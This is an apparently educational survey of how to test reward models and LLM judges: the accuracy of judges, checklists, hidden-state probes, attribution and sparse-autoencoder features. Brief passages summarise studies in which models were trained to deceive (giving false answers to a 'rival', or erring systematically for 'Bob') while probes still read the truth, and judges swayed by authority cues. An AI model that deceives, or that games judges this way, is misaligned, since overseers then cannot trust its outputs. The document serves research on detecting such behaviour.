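On hard natural language reasoning problems, the judges' accuracy fell below chance. If a judge always settles on the same wrong answer to a three-option question, it rejects every correct solution. If the wrong solutions are split evenly between the two wrong options, it also accepts the half that match its answer, so its balanced accuracy is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. Accuracy well below chance can therefore suggest that a judge is relying on its own answer.

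Models that could solve a problem did not necessarily judge answers to it well. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had success rates close to 100%, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two Qwen3 reasoning models as judges, error detection still fell as the generators improved, despite the judges' longer reasoning.

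More recent results show smaller models doing better, at least with suitable prompts. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with two frontier models at checking competition proofs. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to about 25% less consistent. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen evidently could check the proofs, but did not do so reliably with a general judging prompt.

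Proofs at university and doctoral level were harder to check. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that the frontier models of mid-2026 still missed critical errors in them, and that models better at proving were not necessarily better at checking.

### Judging code

Code suits this kind of research because experimenters can often run a program to find out whether it works. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested more than 50 reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. Many scalar models did well at picking the program that works. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for example, chose correctly in 87% of the pairs that tested this. But most models did substantially worse on real bug fixes from GitHub than on contest problems, and few could distinguish degrees of partial correctness.

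On other pairs, which differed in speed, the Skywork model got 65% right and Themis-RM-8B, which Paul and colleagues trained on more than 350,000 code preferences, got 84%. Both reward models come from Qwen3 models of the same size. As with the factuality scores that Malik and colleagues reported, preference data made a large difference to similar starting models, and it is again unclear whether the data added knowledge or taught the models to use what they already had.

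*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested LLM judges on programs that behave identically but look different, in five programming languages. Superficial changes swayed all the judges, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. In one example, adding a cue of authority led a judge to accept a faulty program it had rejected.

A predictor of correctness may also be accurate because it picks up on the problem rather than the program. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge their own work with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers ran the programs to see which were correct. They then compared how well six predictors of correctness, including the probability of "Yes" and probes on hidden states, worked on another programming language or benchmark.

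AUROC is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A probe on Qwen3-Coder's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.88 in the language it was trained on and 0.79 in other languages. Using the probability of "Yes" as the predictor gave a lower AUROC, about 0.76, in both cases. These figures mix programs written for different problems. Among programs for the same problem, in a language the probe wasn't trained on, every predictor's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64.

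Much of the apparent skill came from recognising which problems a model tends to fail. The researchers trained another probe on Qwen3-Coder's hidden state before it had written any code, when there were no errors to detect. In familiar languages, this probe scored 0.891, compared with 0.886 for one that read the finished program. For gpt-oss-20b, however, the early probe scored 0.720 and the later one 0.851. Probes on reward models therefore need controls for question difficulty.

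Campos and colleagues also searched for the part of the hidden state that determines the verdict. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, copying a six-dimensional component from one judging run into another produced the intended "Yes" or "No" more than 90% of the time. But in new programming languages, a probe on that component predicted whether the verdict was right barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58.

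Neither model has a reward head, so these results are only indirect evidence about reward models. The warning about mixing problems still applies, because Bradley–Terry training never compares answers across prompts, and a reward model could score answers to easy questions higher without checking them.

### A checklist for technical reward models

Many of these figures come from small or older models. The reward models in the two studies that altered questions have at most 8 billion parameters, and the 15 judges in *Variation in Verification* include none of the models released in 2026. Paul and colleagues found that larger models within a family judged functional correctness better, so current large reward models may well make fewer of these errors. The difficulty with strong generators may last longer, because policies improve as well as judges. Experimenters should therefore treat the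 published error rates as reasons to run a test, and measure the rates afresh on their own reward model:

1. Check that the base model can do each calculation. For a scalar reward model, it should do so without written reasoning. Analyse the steps it can't do separately.
2. Delete the question, swap it for another, and change its numbers. Repeat the test on solutions that do not restate the question. If swapping does no more harm than deleting, the reward model is probably not comparing the question with the solution.
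3. Change one result and leave the later steps alone, then make a second version that carries the error through. In Jeff's case, the second version would have 3 + 3 = 7 miles a day and 35 miles a week. A reward model that catches only the first version is probably detecting contradictions without checking the sum.
4. Reword, lengthen and shorten correct solutions. In code, rename variables and rewrite comments.
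5. Collect wrong answers from the current policy and from a stronger model. *Aletheia* (2026) tests code verifiers on generators stronger than those in their training data, on wrong programs very close to correct ones, and on programs altered to mislead. The same conditions suit mathematics.
6. Compare answers to the same question, and report how much selection could have gained as well as how much it did gain.
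7. Include material from outside the training domain, such as scientific reasoning for a mathematics model or real repositories for a model trained on contest code.

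## Reading correctness from hidden states

When a reward model scores a polished false answer above a correct one, it may have failed to detect the error, or it may have detected the error but given style more weight. A probe can help distinguish these cases if the experimenter tests it on the pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly.

### Training the probe

The answers come from the four-version test. Each is about a fact the base model knows, and is either true or false and either polished or plain. The experimenter feeds each prompt and answer to the reward model exactly as when scoring it, saves the last token's hidden state at every layer, and then does the same with the base model.

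The reward head receives the final-layer state. It is also worth probing the token that completes the claim, such as "Apple" in an answer about Beats Music, because the network may detect an error there but not carry that information to the end of the answer. This matters most for the base model, since nothing in its pretraining required it to represent at the end of an answer whether the answer was correct.

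If a pair's true and false answers have hidden states h_t and h_f, a standard probe learns weights u such that

P(the probe ranks the pair correctly) = σ(u·(h_t − h_f))

This has the same form as a scalar reward model's comparison, with u in place of w. A probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries has 4,096 weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred pairs, so only its accuracy on held-out facts counts. A penalty on large weights helps limit overfitting.

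All versions and paraphrases of a fact should be on the same side of the train-test split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) follows this rule by dividing questions into five folds and testing each fold with a probe trained on the other four. The names in the answers can also reveal the label. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the identifier in an answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98, without any hidden states. Each name should therefore appear equally often as a true answer and as a false one.

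The best layer for reading correctness varies. Mallen and colleagues use the earliest layer whose AUROC above chance is at least 95% of the best layer's. Huo and colleagues found that the top layer worked best in the two reward models they checked. Experimenters should report results for every layer and, if they need to pick one, use separate validation facts to choose it.

Several cheap controls show what else could explain a good result:

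| Control | What it means if the control does as well as the probe |
|---|---|
| Always guess the more common label | The accuracy comes from unequal class sizes |
| Train a classifier on the words, length and formatting of the text | The probe may be reading surface form |
| Train the same probe on an unrelated model | The information is not specific to this reward model or its base |
| Train the probe on shuffled labels | Information is leaking between the training and test sets |

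Correctness probes should be checked separately for reliance on length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe that predicts whether a model's program will pass its tests, but prompt length alone reached 0.657. The paper controls for length by subtracting from each entry of the hidden state the value predicted by a linear regression on length.

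### Comparing the probe with the reward score

The most useful test compares the probe with the reward on held-out conflict pairs, where the true answer is plainly written and the false one is polished. The experimenter counts how often each ranks the true answer higher on the same pairs. Suppose that out of 200 pairs the final-layer probe gets 170 right (85%) and the reward gets 90 right (45%). The state entering the reward head then contains a direction that separates most true answers from false ones, but the head's weights point in a different direction. The standard errors are about 2.5 and 3.5 points, so sampling noise could explain a gap of 4 points but not one of 40.

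| Probe | Reward score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The information is present and the score agrees with it, though the score may depend on another cue |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The information is present but does not decide the score |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The probe is inadequate, or the score follows a cue that happens to favour the true answers, such as plainness |
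| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | There is no evidence that the reward model holds the information in this form |

If the probe is accurate and the reward is not, the next step is to test the reward model on pairs with matched styles. If it ranks those correctly, it does respond to truth, but style outweighs truth in the conflict pairs. When the information reaches the final layer, editing the reward head might be enough, as in the bias corrections by Fein and colleagues or the similar method in *HARVE* (2026). When a probe can read the information only at the claim, the network probably does not carry it to the last token.

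*Represented but Not Used* (2026) found a similar mismatch in language models acting as agents. In 34% to 58% of the situations tested in a grid navigation task, a linear readout of the hidden states ranked the moves correctly but the model chose a wrong one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

An inaccurate probe is harder to interpret when the reward is accurate. The reward head is one possible linear probe of the final state, so if a probe trained on that state is less accurate than the reward, either it learned poorly or its training pairs lacked a cue that the reward uses. At earlier layers, even several decoders can miss information that affects the output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, three different decoders failed to read the answer from the hidden states, but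 adding a vector to those states still steered the output.

When both are inaccurate but the base model's probe is accurate on the same pairs, reward training may have removed the information or changed its form.

### Evidence that correctness is readable

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, tested an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 3,000 instances from the MATH problem set. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each solution, compressed the average to 50 numbers, and trained a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was right. The classifier was about 80% accurate at every layer in five-fold cross-validation. Llama got about 47% of problems right in their main experiments, so always predicting "wrong" would be roughly 53% accurate.

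That figure compares solutions to different problems, so the classifier could do well partly by recognising hard problems. Guo and colleagues ruled this out in a second experiment by comparing solutions to the same problem. They trained SWIFT, a small linear scorer that uses hidden states from every layer and token, and had it choose among 64 solutions to each problem. Accuracy rose from 47.2% to 62.6%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a reward model about the same size as the policy, reached only 53.4%. SWIFT had the advantage of training on correctness labels for the policy's own solutions. Still, the result shows that the policy's hidden states contained usable information about correctness that the reward model's scores did not reflect.

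In 2023, Mallen and colleagues tested whether the truth can still be read from a model's hidden states when its answers are wrong. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob", such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than those in training. The probes transferred well in the middle layers and less predictably in later ones. But the fine-tuning rewarded correct answers to Alice, which favored keeping the truth accessible, and preference training may not do the same.

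### MRMBench

MRMBench, from Huo and colleagues, probes reward models themselves. It trains a linear classifier for each of six properties on the final hidden state: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels come from existing datasets of rated answers. In the easier version, each property has two classes.

Probes on reward models usually read correctness better than probes on comparable models without preference training. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69.4%, while probes on four Llama 3.1 8B reward models scored between 70.3% and 75.6%. Probes on Gemma 2 27B scored 59.5% without preference training and about 72% with it.

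However, these accuracies may be weak evidence that correctness can be read from the hidden states. Three unrelated reward models, built on Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, all scored exactly 74.5%. The most likely explanation is that their probes gave every answer the same label. The Gemma 2B reward model also scored 71.7% on helpfulness in both the two-class and the three-class versions, as it would if its probe labelled every answer "helpful", because that class contains the same answers in both.

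If 74.5% is indeed what constant guessing earns, only two of the models listed beat it on correctness. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) measures a probe by the share of the available improvement it achieves:

recovery = (accuracy − majority share) / (1 − majority share)

The best model, URM-Llama-3-8B, scored 77.2%, a recovery of (0.772 − 0.745) / 0.255 ≈ 11%. The other probes may still detect some information. About 60% of their training answers were correct, so their cut-off may have suited the training set better than the test set. Ranking pairs of answers would avoid that problem. The labels also measure more than truth, because an answer must include all necessary details to get the top correctness rating.

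Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, one for each combination of two starting models and five amounts of preference data, and then used each to train a policy. For every property, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. More preference data could have improved both, so the correlation does not show that the rewards depended on the information the probes detected.

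They also measured how close an answer's hidden state lies to the average states for each property, and took a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that property. Discarding answers far from all these averages during policy training raised the win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. Distance therefore seems useful for spotting unreliable rewards. But it does not measure what the reward relies on, because an answer can resemble typical correct answers without its correctness affecting the score.

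### The case against reading much into probes

A network has to represent whatever determines its output, but that need not include whether an answer is true. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes this point by contrasting refusal, which the model itself determines, with correctness, which depends on whether its answer matches the world. Similarly, a reward model has to represent whatever makes its score high, which may only be something that correlates with correctness.

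A weak baseline can also make hidden states look better informed than outputs. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states of correct and wrong answers over 50 questions. They used this average as a direction and scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 44.4% to 66.5%. The lower figure came from comparing the probabilities of the answers' full text, which penalises unusual wording. A baseline less affected by wording would label the options with letters and compare the letters' probabilities.

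Across five models, the gains were largest on TruthfulQA (38 to 52 points), whose questions invite common misconceptions. The cautious wording of true answers could account for some of this gain. A direction trained on the science questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, and in two of the three models that Armstrong and colleagues compared, the directions for the two sets were nearly at right angles. A probe that reads correctness on one kind of question may therefore fail on another, so its training facts should resemble those in the test pairs.

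Other studies have compared hidden states with different output baselines and also found an advantage. Gekhman and colleagues found that probes ranked answers better than P(True), a fairly strong baseline. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models on hidden states often estimated statistics more accurately than the models' text did, especially for less common statistics. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, adding hidden states to a combined output baseline raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. P(True) is a closer match than a lettered prompt to a scalar reward model, which scores one answer at a time, because a lettered prompt lets a model compare all the options at once. An experimenter who claims that a probe has found hidden knowledge should show that the probe beats both baselines.

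Even if hidden states predict whether a model will answer correctly, the signal may not be specific to that model. *Masked by Consensus* tested this with probes that read three models' hidden states at the end of a question. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, a probe on a different model's hidden states usually predicted a model's correctness about as well as a probe on its own. But the models succeeded or failed together on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that only predicted one model's success would also look accurate for another.

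The researchers therefore tested the probes on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In factual tasks, a model's own hidden states now had a small advantage, of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when the comparison included a larger outside model. This advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from the model's own memory. The researchers found no advantage in mathematics. If a probe on a reward model's hidden states detects mathematical errors, that is therefore poor evidence that the reward model inherited knowledge from its base model, since a probe on almost any capable model might detect them too.

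Hidden-state features that seem to separate good reasoning from bad may instead reflect whether a solution is finished. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) found such features in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning. But 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward solutions were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A classifier that saw only the text reached an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out solutions, and one given only the length and two signs of a finished solution averaged 0.70.

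This effect could account for some of Guo and colleagues' 80% and some of SWIFT's success at choosing among solutions, because unfinished solutions are easy to reject. A fairer test would compare only finished solutions to the same problem that are similar in length.

### When a truth probe measures something else

A probe cannot distinguish two properties that have identical labels in its training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed how this can mislead, using a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases to detect the true bit is equally trained to detect the prescribed answer.

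Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with reinforcement learning until it gave rivals the false answer every time. The true answer could still be read from the final layer's hidden states. A probe trained on both ally and rival cases had an AUROC of 1.000, while a probe trained only on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 when tested on rivals. So a probe can fail even when the information is present, and its low score can make it look as if the model had hidden or inverted the truth. The probe trained on both kinds of case had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the true answer, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a probe could recover a fact from the model's memory.

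In reward modelling, truth and polish can coincide in the same way. If the true answer in every training pair is also the polished one, the two labels are identical. In conflict pairs they are opposites, so the probe's accuracies for truth and polish add up to 100%, ignoring ties. A truth accuracy of 30% on these pairs means that the probe picks the polished answer 70% of the time, not that the reward model no longer represents the fact. Training on all four versions in equal numbers separates the two labels. Truth and rater preference also need to be separated, so the training set should include facts that raters tend to get wrong.

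The ally-trained probe also worked perfectly in earlier layers, which fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that probes on middle layers transfer best. The final layer seems the most prone to this confusion, and the reward head takes its input from that layer.

When comparing two models, training a new probe for each can change the result by itself. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. With a new ally-trained probe for each prompt, AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained under one reference prompt scored at least 0.875 under all 14. An experimenter comparing a reward model with its base should therefore test the reward model with both a probe trained on the base and a new probe trained on the reward model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) applies an unchanged probe to models after reinforcement learning. If only the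 new probe works, the information is still available, but the reward model probably represents it differently.

### A preference probe that fell from 95% to 65%

The history of one study shows how far such errors can move a result. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether the hidden states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking reveal which of two replies a person preferred. Ouro is a looped transformer, meaning that it runs the same layers several times for each token. The study concerns preference and not truth, but the method is the same. These are the accuracies in its three versions:

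| Readout | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network that compares both replies | 95.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between replies | 84.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% |

The neural network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the first version always tested it with the preferred reply first. In a rerun, its accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. Averaging the scores over both orders gives the corrected figure. An earlier check missed the problem because swapping the replies did move the scores in opposite directions, but a constant bonus for the first position raised them all.

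The linear probe's high accuracy came from leakage. In version 1, Kirin turned each pair into two rows, one with the difference between the hidden states and one with its sign flipped, then split the data by row. Many test rows were therefore exact negatives of training rows. The same mistake lowered the accuracy of a second probe, which labelled replies one at a time, to 21.75%. Kirin took this below-chance result as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison, but has since withdrawn that conclusion.

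Version 2 fixed the leak but introduced an error that lowered the measured accuracy. It cut off the end of long conversations, the only place where the two replies differ. This made the inputs identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with, and the scoring rule counted all 649 as mistakes.

The corrected probe still beats choosing the longer reply, which gets 51.8% of the pairs right. But Ouro was never trained as a reward model and has no reward head, so it produces no preference score that could depend on what the probe read. Even on a real reward model, a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present. To test whether the score depends on that information, researchers would have to trace how the model computes the score and then change the parts that seem to carry the information.

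## Tracing a score to layers, components and features

A reward model scores every answer along one fixed direction in the hidden state, w, whereas a probe learns its own direction. Each hidden state is the sum of everything the layers have added to it, so an experimenter can calculate how far each addition moved the score. This method, called attribution, needs no labels or extra training, and it measures contributions to the score itself rather than detecting information that the score may ignore.

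### Splitting the score

In a model with L layers, the last token's final hidden state is

h = e + Σ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ), summed over layers ℓ = 1 to L

where e is the vector the token starts with, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer ℓ. Putting this into r = w·h + b gives

r = w·e + Σ (w·a_ℓ + w·m_ℓ) + b

A 32-layer model therefore yields 65 contributions and a constant. For a preference pair, the experimenter subtracts one answer's contributions from the other's. This cancels the constant, and also the first term if both texts end with the same token.

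Most current models also rescale h just before the reward head. Llama models divide it by its root mean square, s, and multiply each entry by a learned weight. Rescaling every contribution the same way keeps the split exact, because s is a known number once the model has processed the answer. But s depends on all the components, so removing one changes the contributions of the rest. Nadaf omits the rescaling when splitting the score, which makes the result approximate.

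An exact contribution shows only which component wrote along w, and that component may have relied on information computed by another. Suppose a middle attention layer detects that an answer names the wrong owner of Beats Music and writes this signal at right angles to w, so its contribution is zero. A late MLP then reads the signal and adds −2 along w. Attribution assigns the whole penalty to the MLP, although disabling either component would remove it.

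### Where preference forms in Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf applied this method to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench for each. Nadaf first multiplied the hidden state after every layer by w and recorded the depth at which the gap between the two answers first reached half its final size. Depth is a fraction of the network's layers, so 0.90 is about layer 29 of 32.

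| Category | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the gap appears late for every category. The model may detect errors earlier, because the measurement only captures information once it lies along w.

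The ArmoRM figures are harder to interpret. ArmoRM has 19 outputs for different qualities, and a separate network weights them according to the prompt, so no single direction w produces its score. Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 directions instead. The correctness gap along that average is also very small, so small fluctuations in an early layer can cross the halfway mark.

The component results point to the end of the network too. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of the three main categories. Skywork's most frequent contributors were nearly the same for helpfulness and correctness:

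| Category | Most frequent | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Last MLP (199 of 200 pairs) | Second-to-last MLP (196) | Third-to-last MLP (186) |
| Correctness | Last MLP (199) | Second-to-last MLP (195) | Fourth-to-last MLP (193) |

For each pair of categories, Nadaf divided the number of top-ten components the two categories shared by the number of distinct components in their two lists combined. The ratio was 0.82 to 1.00 for Skywork, so any two categories shared at least nine of the ten components. For ArmoRM it was 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared components.

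Attribution to whole components therefore can't separate correctness from general helpfulness in Skywork. The model may use one measure of quality for both, or it may use different units within the same MLPs, since each MLP has thousands. The correctness pairs also don't control for style, so some of what the late MLPs add on those pairs could be a reward for better writing.

Nadaf also compared w with directions for six concepts, none of which was factual accuracy. In Skywork, all six had positive cosine similarities with w. Confidence and hedging had almost equal similarities, 0.26 and 0.25, despite being near opposites, so the directions probably share something other than the concepts they are named after. Adding each direction to the hidden state raised the score by about 2.9 times its cosine similarity. This constant ratio follows from simple algebra if the directions are added just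 before a linear head, so the experiment adds little to the similarities themselves.

### Attribution did not predict the effects of patching

To find out whether large contributors also matter causally, Nadaf ran activation patching on all 64 attention and MLP components. Each patch copied one component's output from the run on the worse answer into the run on the better answer. If attribution identified the important components, those with large contributions should also have had large patching effects. These are the rank correlations between the two, ignoring sign:

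| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution (5.60), but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP had the largest effect (30.31). For the correctness pair, patching had the most effect in three attention layers between a quarter and halfway through the network. Nadaf's explanation is that other routes can replace a late MLP, while nothing later can make up for damage to an early layer.

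Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, so the study patched only three pairs per model. The choice of pairs also matters, because Nadaf's method copies outputs by position. The tenth token of one text receives the output computed for the tenth token of the other. If the two answers are worded differently, most tokens in the answer receive information about unrelated words, and doing this in the first layer is close to scrambling the text. Moving all the relevant information from one answer to the other should change the score by roughly the gap between their scores, which averaged 6.4 for helpfulness. An effect of 30.31 suggests the patch disrupted the computation instead.

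The negative result is a good reason not to treat attribution as causal evidence, but it doesn't reliably show how often the two methods disagree. A fairer comparison would use many pairs that differ in one fact and have the same number of tokens, such as two answers that name different owners of Beats Music. All the other words would then line up, so a patch would mostly carry the effects of the changed fact.

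### Splitting the score into features

Components are too coarse to distinguish a correct date from a bulleted list, because the same MLP can respond to both. Sparse autoencoders offer a finer division. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Each direction d_i is called a feature, and its activation f_i measures how strongly it is present:

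h = Σ f_i d_i + c + ε

Here c is a constant vector and ε is the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Leaving out the final rescaling, the score becomes

r = Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·c + w·ε + b

The number w·d_i is the feature's weight in the score. Suppose three features differ between the two answers in an invented pair:

| Feature | Difference in activation | Weight in the score | Contribution to the gap |
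|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hedging | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Correct date | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The first answer scores 1.0 higher than the other, mostly because of its formatting. Removing the formatting feature would change the gap to −0.5 and put the other answer ahead, while removing the date feature would only shrink the gap to 0.7. This reward model represents the correct date and rewards it, but the date doesn't decide the ranking.

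In a real model, the error ε also contributes to the gap, and its contribution can be larger than the fact's. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced a reward model's hidden states with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the scores changed. Even in the ten layers where reconstruction worked best, scores changed by 0.65 to 1.14.

The formula also applies only to the final hidden state. A feature in a middle layer affects the score mainly through later layers, so w·d_i is not its full weight. To measure its full effect, an experimenter has to change the feature and rerun the model. Nadaf's software can calculate feature weights but has not yet been used to measure how reward is distributed across features.

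### A reward model built from features

An older reward model built on GPT-J, a language model from 2021, had some features that responded to superficial wording. One was active on the phrase "I don't know" and lowered the score. Removing this feature raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features raised the score for thanks and for concessions such as "I stand corrected", and several lowered it for web addresses. The search looked at the 2,000 answer pairs with the largest score gaps and kept the features whose removal changed the score most, so it could in principle have found one that tracked whether an answer was true. But this reward model was bad at separating better answers from worse ones, and its training data were inconsistent, so its features are weak evidence about current models.

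Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the reconstruction error by building a new kind of reward model, SARM. They trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle of a Llama 3 model, discarded all the later layers, and attached the reward head directly to the feature activations. The score is then exactly

r = Σ f_i w_i

The researchers trained the remaining layers and the head on 80,000 preference pairs. They then collected texts that activated each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe what the texts had in common.

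The paper describes ten of these features. The five that lower the score concern offensive, harmful or illegal content. The five that raise it concern programming and calculation, numerical problem-solving, ethics, supportive guidance and general advice. Zhang and colleagues write that positive features often reflect factual accuracy, but none of the ten is a feature for accuracy.

The example texts for the numerical feature include two calculations of the heat absorbed by water, one ending in 2,496 joules and the other in 2,508. They appear to answer the same problem, in which case at most one is right, so the feature seems to respond to the presence of a calculation. It could still be more strongly active on correct calculations, but checking that would require a separate test.

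The largest SARM model judged 68.5% of the factuality items in RewardBench 2 correctly, far above chance, so it must use something that correlates with accuracy, though the published features do not show what. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the factuality score fell only to 65.7%, while the overall score fell from 73.6% to 68.4%. Most of the model's ability to pick accurate answers therefore does not depend on the autoencoder's pretrained features.

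The researchers also built smaller versions from the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, each of which kept a different number of layers:

| Layers kept | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37.3% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 82.9% |
| 14 | 55.6% | 84.9% |
| 21 | 58.6% | 87.3% |
| 28 | 57.7% | 85.5% |

With ten layers, the model was within 5 points of its best result on safety but almost 9 points short on factuality. Recognising a harmful request may need less processing than checking a claim. The 14-layer version did nearly as well as the deeper ones, so a reward model does not need the last layers to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Skywork's preference gap may appear late partly because information lines up with w only in later layers. But each version had its own training run, which could have moved useful information into earlier layers.

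### Searches for safety features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features in reward models trained specifically on safety. They built these models from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B Instruct, using about 102,000 pairs, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each. They then ranked the features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers:

s_i = (A_i − B_i) / (A_i + B_i + C)

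A_i and B_i are the feature's total activations on chosen and rejected answers, and C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received a 5. These include features for insults, hacking, refusing illegal requests and protecting personal data.

The features were good at identifying the training pairs that teach a reward model about safety. Shi and colleagues used them to select 5% of the pairs, reversed the labels on those pairs and trained a new 3B model. Accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 94.9% to 75.1%, but accuracy on ordinary chat did not fall. Reversing a random 5% lowered safety accuracy only to 93.9%. When they instead removed the 4% of pairs that scored lowest on the features, safety accuracy rose to 96.5%.

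Each of these experiments trained a new model, so the results concern the data. In a smaller test of the score itself, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one feature, associated with refusing harmful requests, by five. The scores of the chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The score therefore depends on this feature, at least when the researchers amplify it.

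These results are not evidence about factual truth either way, because the search selected for features relevant to safety. The rating instructions gave a 1 to features with no relevance to safety, such as those for everyday queries. A feature that was active whenever an answer contained a wrong date would have received a low rating and been excluded.

### Searches for style features

Sun and colleagues used a similar method to find features that respond to formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type and one in plain text. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version, and set the ten best to zero while the reward model scored answers. The features came from existing autoencoders trained on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which reconstructed the reward models'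 hidden states well only in the first ten layers, so the search did not cover the other 22.

Of the 100 strongest candidates, most were in the second to fourth layers. Removing the top ten had this average effect on six reward models' accuracy in RM-Bench:

| Setting | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Easy (better answer is more elaborate) | −5.1 points |
| Normal (styles match) | −1.0 point |
| Hard (worse answer is more elaborate) | +7.3 points |

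In terms of the four-version test, a smaller style effect and a nearly unchanged truth effect would produce this result. The result is also causal evidence that the rankings depend on these features. Skywork's accuracy in the Hard setting rose from 47.3% to 56.5%, which is still close to chance. Elaborate answers differ in length as well as formatting, so suppressing formatting features would not necessarily remove a preference for length.

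Removing the same features did not work equally well in every reward model. Sun and colleagues found the features in Skywork and then removed them from a Tulu reward model. Tulu's Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its Normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Formatting features can therefore carry information that some reward models also use to judge content.

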